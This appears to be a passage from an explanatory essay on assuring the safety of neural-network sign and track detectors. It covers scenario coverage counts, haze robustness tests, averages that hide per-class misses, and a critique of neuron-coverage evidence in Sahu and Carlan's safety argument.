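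These conditions have 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every combination that is viable. The example dataset has about 52,000 pictures of 43 classes of sign. Covering every combination for every class would take at least 74,304 pictures, so the dataset has gaps unless many combinations are impossible. Hawkins adds synthetic rain, fog and glare to fill some of the gaps. Pairwise scenario coverage would need only 183 cells for each class, but it could miss a fault that occurs only when rain, glare and damage are all present.

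The network is also tested with increasing haze, and its score stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. These tests give more direct evidence about safety than a neuron count does, because they measure errors under a named condition. But an average can hide a serious failure. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector could meet the 95% requirement while missing one sign in twenty every time it appears. Saliency maps might help an engineer work out what the missed signs have in common, though Hawkins's evidence doesn't include any maps.

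Sahu and Carlan do use neuron coverage in a safety argument. They combine four kinds of evidence to argue that a test set is adequate: coverage of labelled scenarios, tests with added noise, coverage of neuron activation patterns, and a monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs during operation. They use the activation patterns to detect feature combinations missing from the tests. If a coverage figure is below its target, engineers add pictures and check whether the network's measured performance falls, which would mean the new pictures have exposed weaknesses.

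Sahu and Carlan applied this process to a stop-sign recogniser and a network that finds railway tracks, and performance fell on both enlarged test sets. But the process favours pictures that lower performance and combines several ways of finding them, so the fall doesn't show that neuron coverage was responsible. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that it is still unclear how measures of data quality help to detect or reduce defects.

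They also expect engineers to derive the target for each measure from the system's safety requirements. For a test of missed stop signs, an engineer can start from how many misses are tolerable. No comparable calculation exists for neuron patterns, because the same coverage percentage can leave out harmless combinations in one test set and dangerous ones in another.
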